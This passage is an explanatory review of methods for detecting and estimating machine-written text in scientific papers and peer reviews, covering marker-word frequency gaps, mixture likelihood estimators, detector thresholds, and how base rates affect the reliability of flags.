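# Detecting machine-written scientific text: marker words, trained classifiers and watermarks

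## What detectors look for and how their errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made one available to anyone with a web browser, and scientists soon used such models to draft and edit papers, abstracts and peer reviews (the reports in which other researchers assess a paper before publication). Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, estimated that at least 10% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed with an LLM. Journals and conferences now want to identify these texts, and some act on the results. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, announced in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026) that this track had rejected 178 submissions,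 18.4% of its total, without review. The track chairs relied on scores from Pangram, a commercial detector, in some cases combined with other evidence.

Detection methods fall into three families. Word-frequency methods count marker words, such as "delves", whose use in scientific text rose sharply after late 2022 because language models favour them. Passage scorers rate a single text. Some are trained classifiers, which learn from examples labelled human or machine, and others are training-free detectors, which need no labelled examples and measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Watermark tests use a key to check for a statistical pattern that the generating system put into its word choices.

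### Four kinds of text

"Machine-written" is a loose term. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compared earlier definitions and found that most cover paraphrases, translations and long texts generated from short prompts. A useful division of scientific writing has four kinds: text that a person wrote, text that a person wrote and a model then edited, text that a model drafted from the author's notes, and text that a model generated outright.

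Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used peer reviews to test how detectors treat each kind of text. They took 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before any model could have written them, and had LLMs produce the other three kinds for the same papers. They ran Pangram and a second commercial detector, GPTZero, both of which label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table gives the share labelled "AI". The figures for model text come from the harder of their two test sets, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

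| Kind of text | How Saha and colleagues obtained it | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | Real reviews, 2013–2017 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Edited by a model | Model improves grammar, flow and clarity of a real review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Drafted from notes | Model expands key points from a real review, with the paper at hand | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Generated outright | Model gets the paper and reviewing instructions only | 97.0–99.3% | 95.8–96.0% |

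The jump comes between editing and drafting from notes. The key points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews averaged 679, so a person supplied the main points but a model wrote most of the words.

Whether a detector has misclassified an edited text depends on the rule being applied. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the edited reviews "Human", which is correct if a conference lets reviewers polish their prose with a model but wrong if it bans models altogether. Published error rates depend on the same choice. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results. This figure is a detection rate if the refined abstracts count as machine text and a false positive rate if they count as human text, and the paper reports it both ways.

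Policies tend to draw the line between permitted and forbidden use somewhere within machine-edited text. The NeurIPS chairs considered proofreading and light copy-editing clearly permissible, heavy line editing and translation borderline, and generation from a one-sentence plan clearly forbidden.

### Two questions

People use detection either to estimate what share of a collection a model wrote or edited, or to decide whether a model wrote a particular passage. The first result is a corpus-level estimate, which does not classify individual documents, and the second is a passage-level verdict.

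The word "potential" can help estimate model use across a collection of abstracts but is useless for judging a single one. Kobak and colleagues used data from 2021 and 2022 to project how many abstracts would have contained the word in 2024 without language models. The actual share was 4.5 percentage points higher. This difference, the frequency gap, implies that a model touched at least 4.5% of abstracts. The share could be higher because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential" to it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so that 44.5% now do. Then only about one in ten of the abstracts with the word contain it because of a model, and an editor who flagged them all would mostly flag abstracts that would have contained it anyway.

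In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimate the share of machine-written text in a whole collection without classifying individual documents. Their method finds the mix of human and model word frequencies that best fits the collection. They tested it on old human reviews mixed with generated ones in known proportions. The estimate was off by less than 1.8 percentage points on reviews from the conference that supplied the training text, and by less than 2.4 points on reviews from other conferences. The best alternative, which classified texts one at a time, was off by 6.2 and 11.2 points respectively. The estimator uses only adjectives. A single sentence has just one or two, which is almost no evidence, but several thousand reviews have plenty.

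Detectors can also miss machine-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, but missed 79.8% of the abstracts rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. A flag from such a detector is strong evidence that a manuscript contains machine-written text, but counting flags across a journal full of Muse-Glimmer text would give a total about five times too low.

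### Thresholds and error rates

A passage-level detector gives each text a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate or recall) is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first and then measure the detection rate. Nakajima and Mizuno set the threshold for detectors they had trained at the score exceeded by 1% of 30,925 abstracts that PNAS, a general science journal, published between 2009 and 2018. Detectors miss more machine-written text when the threshold is stricter. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained a detector that reads images of typeset pages. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 92% of the mathematical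 proofs that leading models had written, and at 0.001% it caught about two thirds.

Checking stricter settings also takes a great deal of human-written text. Huang and colleagues set their thresholds on about 350,000 human passages, so at a false positive rate of 0.001% the threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring passages. Estimates from smaller samples are more uncertain. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts, a rate of 0.02% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

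Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform for an editor, who has to choose one. On the 2013–2015 abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, Pangram separated originals from refined versions with an AUROC of 98%. At the threshold they used, it flagged no originals but missed 36% of the refined versions.

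Some error will remain however good the detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the limit with a standard result from decision theory. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that the human source produces text $x$, let $P_A(x)$ be the probability that the AI source does, and suppose that the two sources are equally common. The best possible detector picks the likelier source for each text, so it errs whenever the less likely source was the true one. Its average error is

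$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\}$$

Every text that both a person and a model might write adds to this sum. A better classifier can get closer to the limit but cannot go below it. A longer passage can lower the limit because it may contain more evidence.

### What a flag is worth

An editor can't tell from the error rates alone how likely it is that a model wrote a flagged manuscript. That probability also depends on the base rate, the true share of machine-written texts among those tested.

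Take 1,000 submissions, 100 of them machine-written, and a detector with a detection rate of 90%. It flags 90 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written submissions, and 90 of its 99 flags are correct. If its false positive rate is 10%, it flags 90 human-written submissions as well, and a flag is right only half the time. Now go back to the 1% rate but let only 10 of the 1,000 submissions be machine-written. The detector flags 9 of them, plus about 10 human ones, and again a flag is roughly a coin toss. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

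$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Its flags are correct about 16% of the time when 1% of essays are machine-generated, and 95% of the time when half are.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. A program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on the 1,000 submissions above. Geng and Poibeau point out that a detector with 85% accuracy has a 15% error rate, which may include both false accusations and misses. The number of false accusations also depends on how many texts are checked. Saha and colleagues note that NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

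A detector's score may not be the probability that a model wrote the text, though it often looks like one. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" on an instructor's screen could also be a rescaled model score, a percentile, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. To convert the number into the probability that a model wrote the essay, the instructor would have to know what base rate the developer assumed. The NeurIPS chairs explain that Pangram, as they used it, cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, flags each window whose estimated probability exceeds 0.75, and reports the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore does not mean that a model wrote every word. Scores also depend on window size. When the chairs cut the windows to about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

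The base rate also explains why a detector with unreliable flags can still measure a collection. With the 10% false positive rate, the detector flags 180 of the 1,000 submissions, a flag rate of 18%. Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards with a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{d - f} = \frac{0.18 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.10$$

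This correction recovers the correct 10%, although half of the individual flags are wrong. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, needed such a correction for the mixture estimator. For computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, it estimated a machine-generated share of 13.1% for literature reviews and similar papers and 1.9% for the rest, though both should have been close to zero. Elazar and Antoniak used these figures to adjust their estimates for later years, which assumes that the estimator errs in the same way on new papers as on old ones.

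### Where the labels come from

Measuring a detector's error rate requires texts of known origin. For human writing, researchers use text from before ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues trained on conference reviews from 2018 to 2022. Huang and colleagues used papers posted between 2019 and 2021 to arXiv, a server that does not require peer review. They chose only papers that were never revised afterwards, since a later revision could have added model-written text.

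Detector developers generate their own machine-written examples, usually as mirror text. They ask a model to rewrite or continue a known human passage, so that each human text has a machine counterpart on the same subject. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) demonstrates this on an economics paper about citizens' complaints over pollution in China. The prompt gives the model the title, the section and the first 60 words of a passage, and asks for roughly 550 more in the same register. The human text describes the experiment, down to the share of firms treated in each group of cities. The model had no access to the experiment's design, and its continuation speculates about how local officials might respond. A classifier trained on pairs like this could therefore learn to detect missing specifics as well as style.

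Other recipes give the model more source text. Huang and colleagues supply the entire paper except for the target passage. Nakajima and Mizuno have the model compress each abstract into key points and expand them again, so their detection rates apply to something close to drafting from notes, while Goldsmith-Pinkham's recipe is nearer to outright generation. A detection rate from one recipe may not hold for another. Kobak and colleagues need no text labelled as machine-written because they compare 2024 with the trend of earlier years, but the text from those earlier years must still be human-written.

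Nobody knows for certain which papers published since ChatGPT contain machine-written text. Elazar and Antoniak say that errors on such papers are practically impossible for them to evaluate. Researchers can report only the flag rate, which is the share of texts flagged when their true origin is unknown. Karr and colleagues distinguish this from the false positive rate. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of their unmodified abstracts from 2013 to 2015, a false positive rate of 0%. The detectors flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of the unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Those flags could be correct detections, false alarms or a mixture, and which they are can't be determined from the texts alone.

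The machine text that researchers generate to train and test detectors may differ from the machine text in submitted papers. Huang and colleagues trained a version of their detector to tell human, model-polished and model-generated passages apart. It labelled many of the model-polished test passages as human, nearly all the rest as polished and hardly any as generated. In recent arXiv papers, it labelled at most 1.1% of text windows in any month as polished, but up to 31.1% as generated. They had not expected this, and suggest that authors now commonly go beyond polishing. Alternatively, real polishing may look different from the output of a one-line prompt.

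Old human text is also an imperfect test of detectors because it resembles current human writing less each year. Much of it has been online long enough for developers to have trained their detectors on it, which would make those detectors look better than they are. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the zero false positives they measured for Pangram on human reviews. For reassurance, they rely mainly on Pangram's own published false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000.

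## Estimating the share of machine-assisted papers from word frequencies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists estimated the death toll by comparing the number of deaths in a country with the number expected from earlier years. They didn't need to know what had killed any particular person. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used the same method on words, comparing their frequencies in abstracts with those expected from earlier years. In an early preprint, which covered abstracts only up to June 2024, they estimated that at least 10% of that year's abstracts had been written with the help of LLMs. With all of 2024 included, the estimate rose to at least 13.5%.

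### The frequency gap

The researchers used 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They first removed publishers' boilerplate, which changed 286,744 abstracts, because when a journal starts adding a copyright line to its abstracts, the words in that line suddenly become more common. For each word and year, they then calculated the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once.

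They then projected how common each word would have been in 2024 without language models. Writing $f_y$ for the share of abstracts that contain the word in year $y$, the projection is

$$p_{\text{human}} = f_{2022} + 2\max(f_{2022}-f_{2021},\ 0)$$

The projection assumes that a word becoming more common in 2022 keeps rising at the same pace for two more years, and that a word in decline stays at its 2022 level. Holding declining words level makes the projected frequency higher, and its gap from the observed frequency smaller, than continuing the decline would. The formula leaves out 2023 data because language models might already have affected that year's abstracts.

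The frequency gap is the observed share minus this projection. In 2024 it was 5.2 percentage points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial". A rare word has a small gap even if its use rises steeply. "Delves" became 28 times as common as projected but still appears in few abstracts.

To see whether vocabulary always shifts this much, Kobak and colleagues ran the same comparison for every year from 2013. "Ebola" was 9.9 times as common as projected in 2015 and "zika" 40 times as common in 2017, but before the pandemic no word exceeded its projected frequency by more than one percentage point. They counted 190 words with unusual growth in 2021 and 454 in 2024. They sorted all 900 unusual words of the period by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which year each came from. The pandemic words were almost all content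 words. Of the 454 words from 2024, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new disease or research topic brings in new nouns, but it is hard to think of anything except language models that would make so many biomedical authors start writing "notably" and "showcasing" at the same time.

Any single marker word appears in only some of the edited abstracts, so the researchers counted abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. As the set grows, however, more abstracts would have contained one of its words even without a model's edits, and adding a second marker word to an abstract that already has one does not raise the count.

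"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" measures the gap between the share of 2024 PubMed abstracts that contain at least one word from a set and the share projected from earlier years. The gap is 13.6 points for a set of 291 marker words that each appear in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and 13.4 points for a set of ten common words ("across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within"). The published figure of 13.5% is the average. The sets share no words, so their agreement suggests that the choice of words matters little, but it does not test the projection, which both use. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so 13.5% means that models helped to write at least 200,000 of them. By comparison, the words "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" together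 had a gap of 6.9 points at their 2021 peak.

The gap was about 5 percentage points for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20 for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7 points for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, 20 for journals from the open-access publisher Frontiers, and 41 for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suspect that native English speakers use models as often as others but delete the words that sound unnatural. They argue that the true overall share may be closer to the highest group figures, above 30%, but this cannot be confirmed from the frequency gap.

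### From a lower bound to an estimate

The gap understates model use for two reasons. Some edited abstracts contain none of the chosen words, and others contain one that the author would have written anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, set out to correct for both. Let $b$ be the share of documents that a model wrote or edited and $q$ the share of all documents that contain a given marker word. Let $p_{\text{human}}$ be the share that would contain the word if there were no models, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ the share of model-assisted documents that contain it. Then

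$$q = (1-b)\,p_{\text{human}} + b\,p_{\text{LLM}}$$

and solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{q-p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}}-p_{\text{human}}}$$

Nobody can observe $p_{\text{LLM}}$ in published papers, because nobody knows which papers are model-assisted. But it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be, and so gives the smallest possible $b$:

$$b \ \ge\ \frac{\text{frequency gap}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

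The numerator, $q-p_{\text{human}}$, is the frequency gap. The bound is higher than the gap itself because the denominator is below 1.

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from earlier years predicted 33%. The gap is 17 points, so at least 17% of abstracts were written or edited with a model. The new bound is higher because a model can add "these" only to an abstract that would have lacked it. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word and 17 of those gained it, so a model was used on at least 17/67, or 25%, of the 67. If models were used at the same rate on the other 33, the bound for all abstracts is also 25%.

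Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to whole papers as well as abstracts. They used 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of biomedical articles, and kept only those with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. They used the same 379 marker words but took the expected frequencies from a straight line fitted to five years, 2018 to 2022, instead of two.

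The bound depends on which words are in the set. For abstracts in December 2025, the 200 rarest marker words give a bound of only 11%, less than "these" gives alone. Adding more common words raises the bound up to a point, but when nearly every paper would contain a word from the set anyway, a small error in the expected share can change the bound greatly. For example, if the expected share is 99% and the observed share is 99.5%, the formula gives 50%, but if the expected share were really 99.5%, it would give zero. The researchers tried 19 frequency cut-offs, each defining a set of all the marker words below that frequency. To avoid unreliable bounds, they discarded any set whose bound had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate of $b$.

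A lower bound can be far below the true value, but Holzwarth and colleagues treat theirs as an estimate because nearly all documents contain a marker word at the selected cut-off. They reason that $p_{\text{LLM}}$ must then be close to 1, so they set it to 1.

The estimated share for full papers is 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. The table gives the results by section. Machine-assisted text is more likely to contain a marker word when it is longer, so the last column shows the December analysis repeated on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

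| Part of the paper | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers in which a model was used on some part of the text. Much of the prose may still have been written without one, since the estimated chance that a model was used on a randomly chosen passage is only 40%. Authors seem to use models about twice as often for discussion passages as for methods passages.

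To compare countries, the researchers used one fixed set of 251 words. For full papers in 2025, the estimated machine-assisted share ranges from 85% for South Korea and 82% for China to 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all others. Before ChatGPT, 92% of papers from the English-speaking group contained at least one of the 251 words, compared with 79% from the rest. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%.

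For the whole collection in 2025, the fixed set of words gives a bound of 68%, while the set with the highest bound gives 77%. A reasonable change in the choice of words therefore moves the result by nine percentage points.

### How accurate the estimate is

Holzwarth and colleagues call their method assumption-free. They tested it on simulated data, with 100,000 documents a year and 500 marker words. Each word had its own frequency in human documents and was 1.5 to 6 times as frequent in model-assisted ones. They varied the true share of assisted documents from 0 to 100%, and the estimate was always within two percentage points of it.

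The share is harder to estimate in real papers than in this simulation, which draws every word independently and so makes an assisted document very likely to contain at least one marker word. If 100 marker words each appear independently in 2% of human documents and 7.5% of assisted ones, at least one of them appears in 87% of human documents and 99.96% of assisted ones. This makes $p_{\text{LLM}}$ practically 1, the condition under which the lower bound equals the true share.

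Marker words cluster in real papers. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, counted 12 marker terms, with their inflections, in 2.4 million full papers from PMC. "Underscore" appeared in about 20% of papers in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2022. If the estimate that 52% of papers in 2024 were machine-assisted is right, "underscore" must appear in about 35% of assisted papers to produce that 20%. If marker words appeared independently of each other in assisted papers, it would also appear in about 35% of the assisted papers that contain "delve". Kousha and Thelwall found it in 59% of papers with "delve". Some assisted papers evidently contain many marker words, so others must have few or none.

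Clustering makes the estimate too low, and the error can be large even when $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is close to 1. For example, if 85% of papers would contain a marker word without machine assistance and 95% now do, the lower bound is 10/15, or 67%. This assumes that every assisted paper contains a marker word. If only 97% do, the true share is 10/12, or 83%, and if 95% do, it is 100%.

The country comparison is especially sensitive to the value of $p_{\text{LLM}}$, because so many papers from English-speaking countries already contained marker words. Recalculating from the published, rounded figures with a $p_{\text{LLM}}$ of 97% raises the estimate from 37% to roughly 70% for English-speaking countries, and from 72% to roughly 87% for the others. Much of the difference between countries could therefore come from the method.

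The table has a similar discrepancy. A random passage from a full paper comes from one of its sections, so the 40% for such passages should be close to the average of the four section figures. That average is about 49% when weighted by the sections' median lengths, so at least some of these estimates of the true share must be inaccurate.

Other errors push the estimate up. Taking the highest of several noisy bounds favours those with upward errors, though this effect is probably small. If all 19 sets had the same true bound and independent errors at the permitted maximum, the highest would overshoot by a little under five points on average. The sets overlap heavily, so their errors are similar and the real overshoot should be smaller. The researchers chose the cut-off using data for the whole of 2025, so they did not pick it to make December look high. The extrapolated baseline may also contain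 errors, which the simulation could not reveal because it took the human frequencies as known.

A more serious problem is that the tighter bound relies on the assumption that authors who use models would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else. Suppose half of all authors always write "crucial" and never use a model, while the other half never write it themselves but all use a model that always adds it. The expected share of papers containing "crucial" is 50% and the observed share is 100%, so the formula gives 100% as the share of machine-assisted papers, when the true share is 50%. The plain frequency gap gives 50% here, and it remains a valid lower bound whichever authors use models.

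The country results suggest that something like this happens in practice, since authors outside the English-speaking countries used fewer marker words before ChatGPT and appear to use models more now. For 2025, averaging the two groups' estimates, weighted by their numbers of papers, gives about 61%, while applying the same words to the whole collection gives 68%. The pooled estimate gives more weight to papers from authors who rarely used marker words, and those authors seem to rely on models most. The calculation is rough, because the mix of countries in 2025 may differ from the mix over the whole period.

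The 89% could therefore be too high or too low, and its standard error of three points does not account for either possibility. A single rare word gives a much safer lower bound. In the PMC full texts that Kousha and Thelwall analysed, "underscore" rose from about 3% of papers in 2022 to nearly 30% in the first seven months of 2025, a gap of about 27 points. Even if human use of the word had doubled, the gap would still be about 24 points, giving a lower bound of about 24% of these papers.

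Surveys suggest that the true share is well above this lower bound. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used LLMs for writing assistance. That is a share of people, not papers, and a paper with six authors is machine-assisted if just one of them uses a model.

### Other counts from full papers

Kousha and Thelwall compare marker words with plainer words of similar meaning as a control, but do not estimate an overall share. In titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a large database of publications, use of "delve" grew by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024, while "investigate" grew by 9%. "Underscore" grew by 1,062% and "highlight" by 85%. If papers had changed subject or abstracts had become longer, the plain words should have grown at a similar rate. Growth was fastest in the sciences and engineering and much slower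 in the humanities and social sciences.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of articles in Dimensions, a database covering all fields. To keep the estimate conservative, Gray assumed that each word group would have grown in both 2023 and 2024 at its highest yearly rate from 2016 to 2022, and called anything beyond this "surplus papers". The main estimate counts papers that contain at least two of eight words, among them "additionally", "crucial" and "pivotal". Gray expected about 849,000 such papers in 2024 and found 1,580,000, a surplus equal to 12.2% of all papers published that year. As a control, Gray ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", and the surplus was 0.6% for papers with any one of the colours and about zero for papers with two.

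Gray's 12.2% is a frequency gap, so the tighter formula applies to it too. The formula raises the figure only to about 14%, because only 14% of papers would have contained two of the words anyway. Dividing by $1-p_{\text{human}}$ makes a large difference only when most human-written papers already contain a marker word. This is why Holzwarth and colleagues get high estimates from big sets of common words, and why those estimates depend so much on the assumptions above.

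Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, counted marker words per 1,000 words in full papers from the publishers Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS, and compared the distribution of these rates before and after 2022. Siler took the part of the later distribution that does not overlap with the earlier one as the share of assisted papers, which came to 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues object that this works only if people and models never use marker words at the same rate. The method misses a lightly edited paper if its rate matches that of a human-written one, so Siler's figures, like those from the frequency gap, are better read as lower bounds.

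### The mixture estimator

All these methods lack $p_{\text{LLM}}$, the frequency of a word in model-assisted text. For their mixture estimator, Liang and colleagues obtain it by having a model write text and counting the words. In their study of peer reviews, they gave GPT-4 the conference's instructions to reviewers and the papers discussed in their old human reviews, and asked it to review those papers.

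From the human reviews and GPT-4's they computed, for each adjective $t$, the share of human sentences that contain it, $h_t$, and the share of model sentences that contain it, $m_t$. The probability of a sentence $x$ under human authorship is the product of $h_t$ for every adjective in it and $1-h_t$ for every adjective not in it:

$$H(x)=\prod_{t\in x}h_t\ \prod_{t\notin x}(1-h_t)$$

The probability under model authorship, $M(x)$, uses $m_t$ in the same way. If a share $\alpha$ of the sentences in a collection comes from a model, the probability of drawing sentence $x_i$ is $(1-\alpha)H(x_i)+\alpha M(x_i)$. The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

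$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((1-\alpha)H(x_i)+\alpha M(x_i)\big)$$

With a one-word vocabulary, this reduces to the equation for $b$ given earlier. If a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 6% of model sentences, and in 3% of the sentences under study, then $\alpha$ is (3 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 25%. With hundreds of words, the likelihood gives more weight to the words that best distinguish the two sources.

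Because the method's unit is the sentence, $\alpha$ is a share of sentences, not of papers. It measures text that a model substantially wrote and leaves out light editing. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human-written reviews, the estimate hardly moved. When they had a model expand a bare outline into a full review, the estimate closely matched the true share. Word-gap methods, by contrast, can pick up any edit that leaves a marker word behind.

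In validation on reviews, the estimator's error was less than 2.4 percentage points, but it tended to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. For reviews from ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, it gave 1.6% when the true share was zero, 12.6% when it was 12.5%, and 23.3% when it was 25%. No mixture had a true share above 25%, so there is no direct evidence of how the estimator behaves when a model wrote half the sentences in a collection.

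In reviews written after ChatGPT, the estimated share of machine-assisted sentences was 10.6% for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The share showed no clear increase for the *Nature* family of journals. It was higher among reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and lower among reviews that contained "et al.", a sign that the reviewer had cited other work.

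Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), extended the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Most came from arXiv, and the rest from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 15 *Nature* portfolio journals. They used the full vocabulary instead of adjectives alone, which gave more stable results. They also produced the model text in two stages, because a model given only a title would invent results. The model first condensed a human paragraph into an outline, then wrote a new paragraph from the outline. Since the new paragraph has nearly the same content as the original, differences in word frequency should come mostly from style.

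They estimated the word frequencies from 2020 papers and tested them on mixtures made from 2022 papers that predate ChatGPT. The error was below 3.5 percentage points, somewhat larger than for reviews. The test again covered true shares only up to 25%.

By September 2024 the estimate for computer science had reached 22.5% of sentences in abstracts and 19.6% in introductions. Electrical engineering came next, at about 18% for both. In the *Nature* journals the figures were 8.9% and 9.4%, and in mathematics 7.7% and 4.1%. These figures include the few per cent that the method gives for papers written before ChatGPT. In computer science, abstracts and introductions had higher shares than sections on methods and experiments, which agrees with the PMC results.

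Liang and colleagues also compared the share of model text across groups of computer-science papers. In abstracts, they estimated it at 22.9% if the first author had posted three or more preprints in the previous year and 20.0% otherwise. The estimate was 23.0% if the abstract closely resembled another paper's and 18.7% if it did not. Shorter papers had slightly more model text than longer ones. These are correlations, and the researchers consider both that competition in crowded fields may push authors towards models and that models may make papers more alike. They also read 200 computer-science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed using a model.

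### Dependence on the prompt

Researchers measure the frequencies $m_t$ in text they generated themselves, so the values are right only if authors use models in a similar way. To show why this matters, Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that estimated model use in computer-science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024. Both prompted popular models and measured their word frequencies, but *Is ChatGPT transforming academics' writing style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) estimated 35%, while an early version of the study of 1.12 million papers estimated 18%.

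In the one-word example above, a word appears in 2% of human sentences and in 3% of the sentences under study. If the researchers' prompt produces text with the word in 6% of sentences, the estimate is 25%. If they use a prompt that leaves more of the author's wording in place, and the word appears in only 4% of sentences, the estimate is 50%. Less distinctive model text gives a higher estimate because it takes more such text to explain the same rise.

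Validation on mixtures would not catch this error, because the test text usually comes from the same prompts as the training text. Liang and colleagues did try a different prompt for the test text, and the largest error rose to 3.9 points, when they estimated 21.1% for a true share of 25%. But this was a mild test, since both prompts asked for a complete review. Authors' requests vary much more, from smoothing sentences to writing a paragraph from notes, so no single set of model frequencies is correct.

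## Using marker words to judge a single passage

An estimate that models helped with half of a journal's abstracts doesn't identify which ones. The obvious shortcut is to look for marker words in each abstract. Liu and Bu (2024), in *Towards the relationship between AIGC in manuscript writing and author profiles*, did this for preprints about language models. They gave an abstract an AI probability of 1 if it contained "pivotal", "intricate", "realm", "showcasing" or "delve", and 0 otherwise. They used these values, alongside scores from three online detectors, to study which kinds of authors use models.

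Both numbers are too extreme as a verdict on one abstract. Kobak and colleagues cite an early count by Gray in which "intricate" became about twice as common in 2023. If that count is right, roughly half of that year's papers containing the word would have contained it without any model. A 0 is also unreliable, because many machine-assisted abstracts contain none of the five words.

### What one word is worth

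The word "these" shows how to calculate the probability that an abstract containing a marker word is machine-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 were machine-assisted. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against the 33% expected without language models. Of every 100 abstracts, then, 32 were unassisted, and about 10.6 of those would contain "these". That leaves 39.4 assisted abstracts among the 50 containing the word. Finding "these" in an abstract therefore raises the probability that it was machine-assisted from 68% to 39.4/50, or 79%.

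The absence of "these" is also weak evidence. Of the 50 abstracts without the word, 28.6 (57%) are assisted. An editor who flagged every abstract containing it would catch 58% of the assisted abstracts and wrongly flag 33% of the unassisted ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that extends to many words. It uses odds, the probability that a text is assisted divided by the probability that it isn't. Finding a word multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the word's frequency in assisted texts divided by its frequency in unassisted ones. For "these", the ratio is 0.58/0.33, or about 1.8. The odds before the search are 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, so finding "these" raises them to about 3.7, a probability of 79%.

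Most of that 79% comes from the base rate. At a journal where only 10% of abstracts are assisted, the same likelihood ratio raises the probability to 16%. The 68% estimate is also uncertain, because the rise of "these" implies only that at least 25% of the abstracts were assisted. If the true share were 25%, finding the word would raise the probability to about 50%.

### Rare words and long lists

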